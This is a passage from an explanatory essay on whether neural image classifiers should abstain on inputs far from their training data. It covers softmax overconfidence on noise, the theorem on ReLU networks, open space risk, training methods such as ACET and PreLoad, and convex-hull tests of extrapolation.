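# Should neural classifiers abstain far from their training data? Boundary entropy as a measure of confidence off the data manifold

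## Classifiers, decision boundaries, the data manifold and abstention

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs by the object they show or handwritten digits by their value. A neural classifier does this with a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers that a training procedure tunes on labelled examples. The function returns a class for any input of the right format, including inputs that resemble nothing in the training data. Some researchers think the classifier should abstain on such inputs, which means declining to name a class. Others think it should answer anyway, or that an option to abstain gives little protection when engineers add it after training. Much of the dispute concerns security, because an attacker can choose inputs that no ordinary user would send.

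A standard test case is MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a small network on these digits and then tested it on random noise. The network could only choose among the ten digits, so it classified every noise image as a digit. It assigned the chosen digit an average probability of 91% on Gaussian noise (random values drawn from a bell curve) and 83% on uniform noise. Grezes (2023), in *Finite Gaussian Neurons*, likewise found that a typical digit network often assigns more than 50% probability to a single digit when the image is pure noise.

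### From scores to class regions

The last layer of the network produces one number per class, called a logit. Logits can be negative and have no fixed scale, so a function called the softmax converts them. *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix*, a study of which digits such networks confuse, gives the standard formula (2024):

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_C)]

Here zᵢ is the logit for class i, C is the number of classes and pᵢ is the resulting probability. The probabilities are positive and add up to 1. Confidence is the largest of them, the probability assigned to the predicted class.

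Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, since adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing. The exponential turns modest differences into very unequal probabilities. If nine of ten logits are equal and the tenth is higher by 2, the confidence is 45%. It rises to 86% with a lead of 4 and 98% with a lead of 6. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute confident answers on noise to this steepness. An unfamiliar input rarely produces ten nearly equal logits, and a small lead is enough for high confidence. In some common networks, the lead keeps growing as the input moves away from the data.

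A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. *zoNNscan* (Jaouen and Le Merrer, 2018) also defines boundaries by equal scores. Two tied classes can have a confidence of at most 50% each, so an input with higher confidence is not on a boundary. It may still be very close to one, because the output at a single point does not show how quickly the scores change nearby.

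The boundaries divide the entire input space into class regions. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, the input space for MNIST is a cube with one dimension per pixel. Jaouen and Le Merrer sampled points throughout this cube and found that the class "8" dominated it for their network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, "truck" covered most of the space. This allocation is a by-product of fitting the real images, since nobody had trained the networks to classify static as an 8 or a truck.

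Class regions can also be narrow around real data. Grezes took images of an 8 and a 3 that a network classified correctly and plotted the network's predictions on flat slices of input space passing through both images. Moving at right angles to the line joining the images almost always led into the region of some other digit.

### The data manifold

An MNIST image measures 28 by 28 pixels, so it is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. Even if every pixel could only be black or white, there would be about 10²³⁶ possible images. Almost all of them would look like static, and only a tiny fraction would be recognisable digits. Small changes to a digit usually produce another recognisable digit, as when a 6 is slanted a little or its stroke is thickened. These observations suggest that natural images lie along a thin, curved sheet with few independent directions of movement. Mathematicians call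 such a lower-dimensional shape a manifold, and the data manifold is the one on or near which natural data are assumed to lie. An off-manifold input lies away from it, whether close to some natural image or far from all of them.

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates the dimension of image datasets from how the number of neighbouring images grows with distance. Doubling the search radius doubles the number of neighbours on a line, quadruples it on a surface, and multiplies it by 2^d in d dimensions. The estimates are between 7 and 13 dimensions for MNIST and between 26 and 43 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 150,528 pixel values each.

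The data manifold remains a working assumption, and Pope and colleagues concede that nobody can be sure a given dataset resembles points sampled from one. Estimates of a dataset's intrinsic dimension also depend on the method. In *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025), seven of eight methods gave estimates between 8 and 15 for MNIST's images of the digit 1, and the eighth gave 85.

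The shape of the manifold is also disputed. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) argue for several disconnected manifolds, roughly one per class. Any image of a 2 can probably be morphed into any other through a series of 2s, but a morph from a 2 to an 8 is likely to pass through images that are neither. They found that image generators trained separately on each class outperformed a single generator with the same computing budget on most of their datasets, and that the estimated dimension varied between classes. *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) raises the more basic objection that most real data branch and change dimension from place to place, which a manifold in the strict sense cannot do. *Almost-Isometric Embeddings of Graphs into Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) shows that any finite set of points fits on some smooth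 two-dimensional surface with its distances almost unchanged, if the surface can bend as much as necessary. The manifold hypothesis therefore restricts nothing unless it also limits how much the manifold can bend.

These objections do not refute the weaker claim that natural data are low-dimensional and fill a tiny part of the space. That claim is enough to justify "off-manifold" as a rough description, but not to calculate an exact distance from the manifold, because researchers have only a finite sample of points and must guess the shape between them.

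### Three reasons for doubt

Discussions of abstention often run together three situations in which a classifier's answer might be doubtful.

An input can lie on the data manifold and still be ambiguous. *Explorations of the Softmax Space* (2025) includes an MNIST image, labelled 6, for which the network spreads its probability over several digits. The output for this image is about as close to the average output for 5s as to the average for 6s. For a cleaner 6, the network assigns a probability of 99.3% to the correct digit. More training data will not necessarily help with the ambiguous image, because some handwritten digits could be either a 5 or a 6.

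An input can also lie just off the manifold. Small random changes to every pixel of the clean 6 produce such an input. If the manifold has 13 dimensions out of 784, then on average less than 2% of the squared length of such a change lies along the manifold, and the rest points away from it. A person still sees a 6, so a classifier that abstains does not give the correct answer, even though there is one.

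Finally, an input can be far from all the data, such as an image of static given to a digit classifier. None of the ten digits is the correct label, so the objection that abstention wastes a good answer does not apply.

The usual terms do not match these distinctions exactly. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection, which covers any input too dissimilar to the training examples. They count deliberately altered images, along with broken sensors, as a possible source of novelty, although an altered image may be very near a natural one. The term "out-of-distribution" describes an input's source, and applies when the input comes from a distribution other than the training distribution. A photograph of an aeroplane sent to a classifier of cats and dogs is out-of-distribution even though it is a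 natural photograph. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that machine learning commonly assumes that test inputs will come from the same distribution as the training data.

An ordinary neural classifier's confidence carries some information about whether an input is novel. Hendrickx and colleagues therefore go too far, as a description of practice, when they conclude that such a classifier can support only ambiguity rejection. Their reason is that it learns how the class depends on the input and nothing about which inputs are common. But when Hendrycks and Gimpel compared a random test digit with a random image of Gaussian noise, the digit had the higher confidence about 90% of the time. The figure was 99% for uniform noise and 85% for typeface letters. Even so, a reader who took a confidence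 of "91%" at face value would be badly misled.

### Entropy as a measure of spread

Confidence uses only the largest output. Shannon entropy uses all of them, and normalised entropy takes the logarithm to base C, the number of classes:

H = −(p₁ log_C p₁ + p₂ log_C p₂ + … + p_C log_C p_C)

A term with probability 0 counts as 0. The result is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when all classes are equally likely. For ten classes, a confidence of 0.9 with the remaining 0.1 spread evenly over the other nine gives 0.9 × 0.046 + 0.1 × 1.954, or about 0.24. Results for other patterns follow.

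| Output over ten classes | Confidence | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on one class, 0.1 on a single rival | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 on one class, the rest spread evenly | 0.9 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 on each of two classes | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 on one class, the rest spread evenly | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 on every class | 0.1 | 1.00 |

The point in the third row lies exactly on a decision boundary, but its entropy is only 0.30. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread, which is related to the presence of a boundary but not the same thing. Jaouen and Le Merrer's zoNNscan index, a measure of boundary entropy, averages entropy over a region around the input.

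### Abstention and Chow's rule

The simplest way to let a classifier abstain is to set a threshold and withhold every answer whose confidence falls below it. Coverage is the share of inputs that still get an answer, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk if answers with higher confidence are more often correct. Engineers plot risk against coverage. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes the error-reject curve, which shows the same trade-off using the share of withheld answers instead of coverage.

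Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit network misclassified 169 of 10,000 test images, an error rate of 1.69%. If a score ranked every error below every correct answer, the network could avoid all its errors by abstaining on the 169 lowest-scoring images, which would leave a coverage of 98.31%. The network's confidence came fairly close to that ideal, ranking a correct answer above an error in about 97% of pairs. But the wrong answers still had an average confidence of 86%, so a low confidence threshold would catch few of them.

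In 1970, C. K. Chow gave the classic rule for where to set the abstention threshold. Let an error have a loss of 1, a correct answer 0 and an abstention c. If the predicted class is correct with probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the classifier should abstain when 1 − p is greater than c, that is, when p is below 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it should abstain when p is below 0.8. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, restrict c to values below 0.5, so that abstaining is always better than giving an answer that is more likely wrong than right.

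In this derivation, p is the true probability of being correct, and the softmax output is only an estimate of it. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that knowing the true probabilities exactly is impossible in practice. Charoenphakdee and colleagues agree that highly flexible models can estimate them unreliably, but note that the rule doesn't need exact values. At c = 0.2, the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, so the estimate only has to fall on the correct side of 0.8.

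It fails even that test on noise. Confidence on the Gaussian noise images averaged 91% and cannot exceed 100%, so more than half of the images must have scored above 80%. Chow's rule with c = 0.2 would have let the network answer on all of those. The true probability of being correct was zero for every digit, but the softmax cannot assign zero to all of them because its outputs must add up to 1.

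Better estimates would not entirely cure this. Imagine a network trained only on the digits 0 to 8, and an image that is a 9 with probability 90%, a 4 with probability 9% and something else with probability 1%. Among the digits the network knows, 4 has nine tenths of the probability. A network that had learned its training distribution perfectly would answer "4" with 90% confidence and be right 9% of the time. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, prove that fixed confidence thresholds can fail in this setting, where a class is missing from training. They also derive the best possible rule for a mixture of ordinary inputs and outliers, which is to abstain when

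(1 − a − b) × (1 − p) + b × (outlier density / training density) > a

Here p is the highest class probability under the training distribution, a is the penalty for rejecting an ordinary input, and b is the penalty for answering on an outlier. The densities measure how common inputs like this one are in each source. If b is zero, the density term vanishes and the formula reduces to Chow's rule. If the training density is zero, the rule is to abstain whatever p is. The formula shows that confidence doesn't account for density, but it is hard to apply because nobody has a representative sample of everything a classifier might be given.

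### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually slightly, to make a classifier get it wrong. In the fast gradient sign method, which Grezes describes, the attacker works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that increases it. With a shift of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, Jaouen and Le Merrer turned a 6 into an image that their network classified as a 0. Stronger attacks repeat the step many times while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. Any claim about security depends on a threat model, which states what an attacker knows and may change. In these attacks, the attacker knows the network in full and may change every pixel, but only by a little; without that limit, the attacker could submit random noise.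 Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, studies a different attacker, who may insert any number of chosen inputs into a stream of natural ones but cannot falsify the labels that the learner receives afterwards. The learner is not penalized for abstaining on inserted inputs, but it is penalized for abstaining on natural ones, since otherwise it could avoid every error by never answering.

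## The view that classifiers should abstain far from their training data

On this view, a classifier should abstain far from its training data because nothing there supports its answers. The training loss measures only a network's answers on the training examples, so two networks that give the same answers on every training image score equally well, even if one classifies all static as an 8 and the other classifies it as a 3. Training therefore determines the decision boundary only where there are data. Elsewhere, the boundary's position results from the network's architecture and the random numbers from which training began.

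In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict sin(x) for x between −π and π. A degree-nine polynomial stays within about 1% of the sine curve in that range but diverges from it completely outside. The network's error was 0.3% inside the training range and 156% from π to 3π. A second network of the same design, given sin(x) and cos(x) as inputs instead of x, had an error of 0.3% in both ranges, so performance on the training range did not show which network would do well outside it.

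They also prove a limit on what can be learned from data in one range. Suppose two candidate functions typically differ by ε in the training range, and each measurement has random noise with standard deviation σ. No method can use n measurements to identify the true function with a guaranteed success rate above Φ(√n × ε / 2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ε = 0.01, σ = 0.1 and n = 100, the limit is 69%, compared with 50% for random guessing. More measurements raise the limit unless the candidates agree exactly throughout the training range, when it stays at 50%. Most of these experiments involve predicting numbers, but a classifier's logits are also functions learned from a limited range of inputs.

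### Why confidence grows far from the data

This matters more because a network's confidence can rise far from its training data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that this happens in a large family of networks that use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The proof has three steps.

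Each unit in a ReLU network is either on or off for a given input. As long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds fixed constants. The logit for class k is then an affine function of the input, which means a linear function plus a constant:

f_k(x) = v_k · x + a_k

Inputs with the same pattern form a flat-sided region, and a network with N hidden units has at most 2^N patterns. The network is therefore piecewise affine, with slopes v_k and constants a_k that are fixed within each region.

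Multiplying an input x by a growing factor α moves it outwards along a ray from the origin. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points, so a ray that leaves a region cannot return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

In that last region, the gap between the logits of the leading class k and any other class j is

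α (v_k − v_j) · x + (a_k − a_j)

The first term grows in proportion to α, and the second is fixed. Confidence equals 1 / [1 + the sum of exp(−gap) over the other classes], so it approaches 1 as the gaps grow.

For example, with two classes and a gap of 0.2α, the confidence is about 0.55 at α = 1, 0.88 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 50. Adding a constant term to the gap only delays this increase. If the gap is 0.2α − 3, the other class leads until the ray crosses a decision boundary at α = 15, but the confidence still reaches 0.999 at α = 50.

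The theorem holds for fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with ReLU or similar piecewise linear units, if the last layer is linear. It also requires that no two classes have identical slopes in a region, because the gap between them would then stay constant. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition, since ordinary training is highly unlikely to produce identical slopes. The result holds in every direction except the rare ones in which two classes tie for the fastest growth. The input must also be free to grow without limit.

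The theorem does not cover some common architectures. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs separately for each input, keeps the logits bounded. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, normally include it. But bounded logits can still produce high confidence. With two classes, logits that differ by 10 give a confidence of 99.995%.

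Other classifiers become less confident far from the data. A radial basis function network computes each logit by adding up contributions from the training examples, and each contribution shrinks as exp(−γ × squared distance). Far from every example, all the logits are close to zero and the softmax assigns each of the K classes a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues prove that every probability is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

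r² ≥ (1/γ) × log[A / log(1 + Kε)]

Here A is the largest total difference between two classes' weights. With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 10, the confidence cannot exceed 11% at any distance above 2.2.

*Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) compares the two kinds of behaviour on two-class problems. On out-of-distribution data, all the fully connected ReLU networks gave probabilities near 0 or 1, while two Bayesian methods that do not use neural networks stayed around 0.5. The ReLU networks were just as certain on these data with few training examples as with many.

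The theorem implies that abstaining based on a confidence threshold works poorly, because the inputs farthest from the data would pass most easily. Dividing every logit by a constant called the temperature, a common correction for overconfidence, does not solve the problem. With a temperature of 10, the confidence in the example above still reaches 0.99995, but at a factor of 500 instead of 50. Abstaining far from the data therefore requires either a different score or a different network.

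### What changes for images

Pixel values have a fixed range, usually 0 to 1, so nobody can move an image infinitely far from the data. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore does not apply directly to images. The remaining question is how confident networks are within that range.

They took images of uniform noise and multiplied the pixel values of each one by an increasing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. Most of the brightened images had values above 1, the maximum for a valid image, so the researchers reset those values to 1. More than 98% of the images still received a confidence above 95% after this change. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values end up at the maximum, which leaves a bright image with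 scattered darker specks.

Unoptimised noise gave more mixed results. The researchers scrambled the pixels of training images or drew random values, then blurred the result. Average confidence on these images was 46% for the MNIST network, 72% for SVHN and 83% for CIFAR-10. The MNIST figure is about half of what Hendrycks and Gimpel found with Gaussian noise, so confidence on noise depends heavily on the network and the type of noise. A confidence threshold would have worked well for that MNIST network, because its confidence was higher on the real digit than on the noise image in 99.8% of pairs.

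Abstaining when confidence is low would not have worked against an attacker. The researchers searched near each noise image for the version that gave the network the highest confidence, changing each pixel by at most 0.3. Average confidence on this "adversarial noise" was 100% for all three networks, although the images still looked nothing like digits or objects. The MNIST network was now more confident on the real digit than on the noise in only 3% of pairs.

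Networks were also confident on natural images from other datasets. The CIFAR-10 network averaged 80% confidence on house numbers and 74% on photographs of classrooms, compared with 95% on its own test images. The MNIST network averaged 82% on EMNIST, an extension of MNIST to handwritten letters. Some of that confidence may be reasonable, since a handwritten O looks like a 0.

### Open space risk

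Computer vision researchers had described the problem several years earlier without reference to neural networks. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, 2013) describes a program that learns to recognise dogs from pictures of dogs, frogs and birds. A support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, separates the dogs from the other animals with a flat boundary. It classifies everything on one side as a dog, including any raccoon that falls there, however far it is from the dogs in the training data.

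They call the region far from all known examples open space, and define open space risk as a ratio of volumes within a large ball around the data:

open space risk = (volume of open space labelled as a known class) / (total volume labelled as a known class)

*Toward Open Set Recognition* leaves the exact extent of open space undefined. A later review, *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020), defines it as everything outside small balls of radius r around the training examples. The original formula covers a single class of interest. *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024) extends it to several classes by counting all the open space that the classifier assigns to any known class.

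An ordinary neural classifier never abstains, so its open space risk is the share of the large ball that is open, which in high dimensions is nearly all of it. MNIST, for example, has 60,000 training images in 784 dimensions. Even if the ball around each image had half the radius of the large one, the small balls together would fill less than one part in 10²³¹ of its volume. The classifier's risk is therefore almost exactly 1, while a classifier that abstained everywhere outside the small balls would have a risk of 0.

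The justification for measuring volume is the principle of indifference, under which all labels should count as equally likely when there is no reason to prefer one. This is a weak basis for estimating error rates, because real inputs are not spread evenly through space. In the MNIST example, a classifier could abstain on 99.9% of open space and still have a risk of almost exactly 1. Scheirer and colleagues present the ratio as only one possible definition. It measures how much space a classifier labels without evidence, which is different from its error rate.

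A classifier can also achieve low open space risk by recognising almost nothing, so the full objective is to minimise open space risk plus a constant times the error on the training data. Their classifier, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second flat boundary parallel to the first, so that only inputs between the two count as dogs. *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) objects that the slab between the boundaries still extends to infinity. A confidence threshold on a ReLU network limits the labelled region even less, because confidence approaches 1 in almost every direction. As the large ball grows, the network gives an answer in nearly all of it.

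### Admission control

Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, uses principles of computer security to argue for abstention. One old principle, fail-safe defaults, is to refuse every request that nobody has expressly permitted, so that a gap in the rules leads to a refusal instead of a break-in. Ordinary classifiers do the opposite and assign a class to every input. Papernot imagines an insurer's model that sorts people into high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes and low risk. If it receives the records of someone who is nearsighted, it must still choose one of the three, and Papernot counts any choice as an error.

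Papernot and Frosst (2019) argue in *How to know when machine learning does not know* that the problem has grown as engineers have replaced hand-built processing stages with single networks that learn the whole task. The older stages restricted which inputs could reach the model. Without them, engineers in effect expect a correct answer for any input that fits the network's input layer.

Papernot's remedy is admission control. The system runs the classifier in isolation, then examines the input and the proposed answer together to decide whether to release the answer. A conventional system can often decide based on who is making the request, but a public prediction service usually has little information about its users, so it has to base the decision on the request itself.

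Papernot doubts that confidence is a good enough basis for deciding when to abstain, because an attacker can alter an input to change the size of the logits and so obtain almost any confidence. High confidence means that the training data support no rival label, but those data may not be relevant to the input. He would instead check for relevant training examples, for instance by finding the input's nearest neighbours in the training set. There is some evidence that such checks also help with ordinary inputs. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) reports higher accuracy after discarding predictions for images that resemble few training images.

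Papernot expects attackers to adapt to any fixed threshold, and claims only that a threshold makes them work harder. The theorems and experiments on abstention under attack bear on whether the extra work is enough to stop an attacker.

A system based on permission needs a description of what it permits. It is easy to require that pixels lie between 0 and 1, but nobody can write down which images in that range are natural, which is partly why engineers use machine learning. The check will therefore usually have to be another learned model, and its designers must then ask how that model behaves far from its own training data.

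### Training networks to be less confident

Hein and colleagues also tried to change the network's behaviour directly. Half the images in each training batch were ordinary examples with their correct labels. The other half were noise, and on these the training procedure penalised high confidence. The researchers call this method CEDA. In a stronger version called adversarial confidence enhanced training, or ACET, the procedure first searches near each noise image for the point of highest confidence and applies the penalty there. ACET minimises

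average error on training examples + λ × average over noise images z of [the largest log-confidence at any u within 0.3 of z]

The limit of 0.3 applies to each pixel, the "error" is the usual cross-entropy loss, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The table gives the average confidence of the CIFAR-10 networks, which can't be lower than 10% because there are ten classes.

| Images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
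|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Noise | 83% | 10% | 10% |
| Adversarial noise | 100% | 98.5% | 11% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80% | 33% | 26% |
| Objects from other classes (CIFAR-100) | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Adversarial examples | 100% | 100% | 63% |

ACET lowered confidence on noise without raising the error rate on ordinary test images, which was 8.4% with ACET and 8.9% with ordinary training. The benefit depended on how much the new images resembled the training images. It was large for house numbers and absent for CIFAR-100, whose photographs show similar subjects to CIFAR-10's. Adversarial examples also received lower confidence after ACET, but confidence still did not help detect them. When a real image was paired with an adversarial example, the network gave the real image higher confidence only 51% of the time, which is about chance.

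The result for house numbers has not replicated well. Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, trained their own CIFAR-10 networks and found that average confidence on house numbers was 84% with ordinary training and 82% with ACET. They did confirm the result for adversarial noise, where ACET reduced confidence to 10%. ACET's protection against adversarial noise therefore looks more dependable than its improvement on unfamiliar photographs.

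Their own method replaces noise with images that fall between the training images. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images, turns each training image into a short list of numbers. An optimal transport calculation then divides a space of random points into cells, one for each training image, while moving the points as little as possible overall. The researchers pick neighbouring cells whose training images have very different compressed forms, blend the two forms and decode the result into an image, which typically shows features of more than one class. Training penalises confidence on these blends. Average confidence on house numbers fell to 13%, and on CIFAR-100 it fell from 86% to 65%. The error rate on ordinary images rose from 5.8% to 7.5%. ACET did better on adversarial noise, at 10% compared with 26%.

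The theorem still applies after either method, because both change the weights of a ReLU network but not its architecture. When Hein and colleagues repeated the brightening experiment after ACET, the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.5 to about 3 × 10¹⁵ on MNIST, but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. ACET helped much more within the permitted pixel range, where the share of reset images with confidence above 95% fell from 99.9% to 3.4% on CIFAR-10, although it was still 50% on SVHN.

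### An extra class that dominates far away

Rashid and colleagues change the architecture with PreLoad, which adds a "none of the above" class. An ordinary logit is a weighted sum of features, the outputs of the second-to-last layer. The extra class's logit is a weighted sum of the squares of those features, and its weights must be positive. If the features grow in proportion to α, the ordinary logits grow at most in proportion to α, while the extra logit grows in proportion to α².

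The earlier example shows the effect. Let the two ordinary logits be 0.2α and 0, and let the extra logit be 0.01α² − 5.

| Factor α | Confidence without the extra class | Probability of the same class with it | Probability of the extra class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.002 |
| 50 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |

The extra class hardly affects the answers at small factors. It becomes the highest-scoring class at a factor of about 34.5, and the classifier abstains from that point on.

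For any network with this extra class, the probability of an original class cannot approach 1 as the input grows. For ReLU networks, under a condition on slopes like the one in the original theorem, the extra class eventually has the highest probability in almost every direction. Both guarantees describe what happens in the limit, not the distance at which abstention begins. That distance depends on the learned weights and could lie well outside the range of valid pixel values.

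The researchers multiplied noise images by 10,000 to place them far from the training data. They set each classifier's threshold so that it accepted 95% of ordinary test images, then counted how many of the scaled noise images it also accepted. Networks with ordinary training accepted more than 99% of them on all five datasets, and PreLoad accepted none. An extra class with an ordinary linear logit was unreliable. On MNIST it rejected all the scaled noise but accepted 99.9% of inputs that lay equally far away in random directions. The theorem would lead one to expect this, because the class whose linear logit grows fastest in a given direction wins there, and training on nearby outliers does not ensure that the extra class's logit grows fastest.

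With realistic images, the squared features made little difference. PreLoad accepted 6.0% of unfamiliar images on average and the linear extra class 5.7%, compared with 51% for a standard CIFAR-10 network. Both extra-class methods had trained on 300,000 miscellaneous images as examples of "none of the above", which probably accounts for most of the improvement over the standard network. A method that fits a probability density to the network's features rejected every far-away input but accepted 38% of the realistic ones. A guarantee about far-away inputs is therefore no evidence that a method performs well on unfamiliar photographs.

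Density also offers a second way to obtain a guarantee. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), which predicts how single cells respond to interventions, estimates the evidence for each prediction from the density of training data near the input's features. Its proof begins like that of Hein and colleagues. As an input is scaled up, it eventually stays in one affine region, so its features move off along a straight line. If the probability density is smooth enough and the affine map preserves the features' independence, the density must fall to zero along almost all such lines. The evidence therefore falls to 0 under the same scaling that drives softmax confidence to 1.

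### Far from the data does not mean unanswerable

Some confident answers far from the data are correct. For example, multiplying every pixel in a clear image of a 6 by 10 produces a brighter picture of a 6 that is far outside the training range. A ReLU network with no constant terms in its layers would still classify it correctly, and with higher confidence, because every logit would be ten times larger.

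*Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes a case in which a rule based on distance from the training data would tend to abstain on the wrong points. The function to be learned repeats in rings around the origin, and the training data cover 61% of one cycle. Anyone who has worked out the repeating formula can match many distant points to places inside the training range and calculate their values almost perfectly. These answerable points were farther from the training data on average than the unanswerable ones (1.16 compared with 0.82). The predictions of several networks trained on the same data also differed more on the answerable points.

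In both examples, the correct answer depends on an assumption that the training data alone cannot confirm, either that brightness does not change a digit or that a pattern continues to repeat. The second network of Aguilar and colleagues succeeded because its inputs encoded the right assumption. Far from the training data, a ReLU network's confidence approaches 1 whether its assumptions are right or wrong, so that confidence does not indicate whether the answer is correct. This is a good reason to abstain when nobody can defend the assumption behind an answer, but it does not show that the answer is wrong.

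## The view that classifiers should answer, or that abstention cannot be added afterwards

The case for abstaining far from the training data assumes that engineers can tell which inputs are far, that confidence is misleading there, and that adding another score to the trained network can compensate for this. Critics dispute each assumption, and some also object that abstention serves certain groups of users worse than others.

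### What counts as far

By one traditional test, a model interpolates when an input lies inside the convex hull of the training set and extrapolates when it lies outside. The hull is the smallest convex region that contains every training example. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) recommends that models record how far they extrapolate. For example, if the patients in a medical training set were all between 25 and 60, the model extrapolates for anyone older or younger. It may also extrapolate for a 50-year-old Hispanic patient, because that combination can lie outside the hull even though the age alone does not. *Should Machine Learning Models Report to Us When They Are Clueless?* (2022) adds that doctors may not want to use a system that never abstains.

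*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows that the test breaks down for images. It uses a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls inside the hull of N earlier points if N is greater than 2^(d/2) / d, and outside it if N is smaller. For the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, the formula requires about 10¹¹⁵ examples. MNIST has 60,000 training images, enough for only about 42 dimensions.

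This is because most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its surface. The outermost 1% of the radius contains 2% of the area of a disc, but 99.96% of the volume of a 784-dimensional ball. A new point is therefore almost always near the surface. It is outside the hull if it lies beyond every training example in at least one direction, and there are far too many directions for a dataset to cover. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) concludes that generalising in many dimensions requires extrapolation, even when the test inputs come from the training distribution.

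A low-dimensional data manifold does not solve the problem if it is curved. A circle is one-dimensional, but a new point on it is always outside the hull of the earlier ones, because the straight edges of the hull cut across the inside. Balestriero and colleagues found that the number of examples needed depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the whole manifold. The number grew exponentially with that dimension, even when the manifold was a one-dimensional curve.

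They found the same pattern in MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet. The share of test images inside the hull fell towards zero as they included more pixels, long before they reached the full image. They also used the 512 features that a network pretrained on ImageNet computes for each image. With 10 randomly chosen features, 90% of ImageNet test images were inside the hull, but 26% were with 20 features and 1% with 30. Networks classify most images outside the hull correctly, so a classifier that abstained on them would withhold nearly all its correct answers.

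Defenders of abstention can reply that the hull is the wrong test of distance. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) had already called it useless when there are more dimensions than examples. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) compares CIFAR-10 with a version in which every image's pixels are randomly shuffled. In both versions the test images are outside the hull of the training images, but the real ones are much closer to theirs. Distance from the hull therefore carries information that a yes-or-no test discards. But the paper measures the shuffled images against their own hull, so the comparison does not show that static lies far from real photographs.

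The result also depends on the coordinates. On a circle, a new point lies outside the hull when its coordinates are horizontal and vertical positions, but between its neighbours when the only coordinate is the angle. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) used an autoencoder to find such coordinates for the last hidden layer of typical networks. There were few of them, and fewer in better networks. Most test inputs were inside the hull in this compressed space. But compression can mislead. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight popular methods for drawing data in two dimensions to the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Each corner lies outside the hull of the others, but none of the drawings preserved this.

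This objection defeats a rule of abstaining outside the hull, but not every rule based on distance. Balestriero and colleagues call for better geometric definitions, and Bonnasse-Gahot agrees that hull membership does not seem to be the relevant criterion. The objection does mean that "far" is undefined until someone chooses the coordinates and the threshold.

### Drift towards a constant prediction

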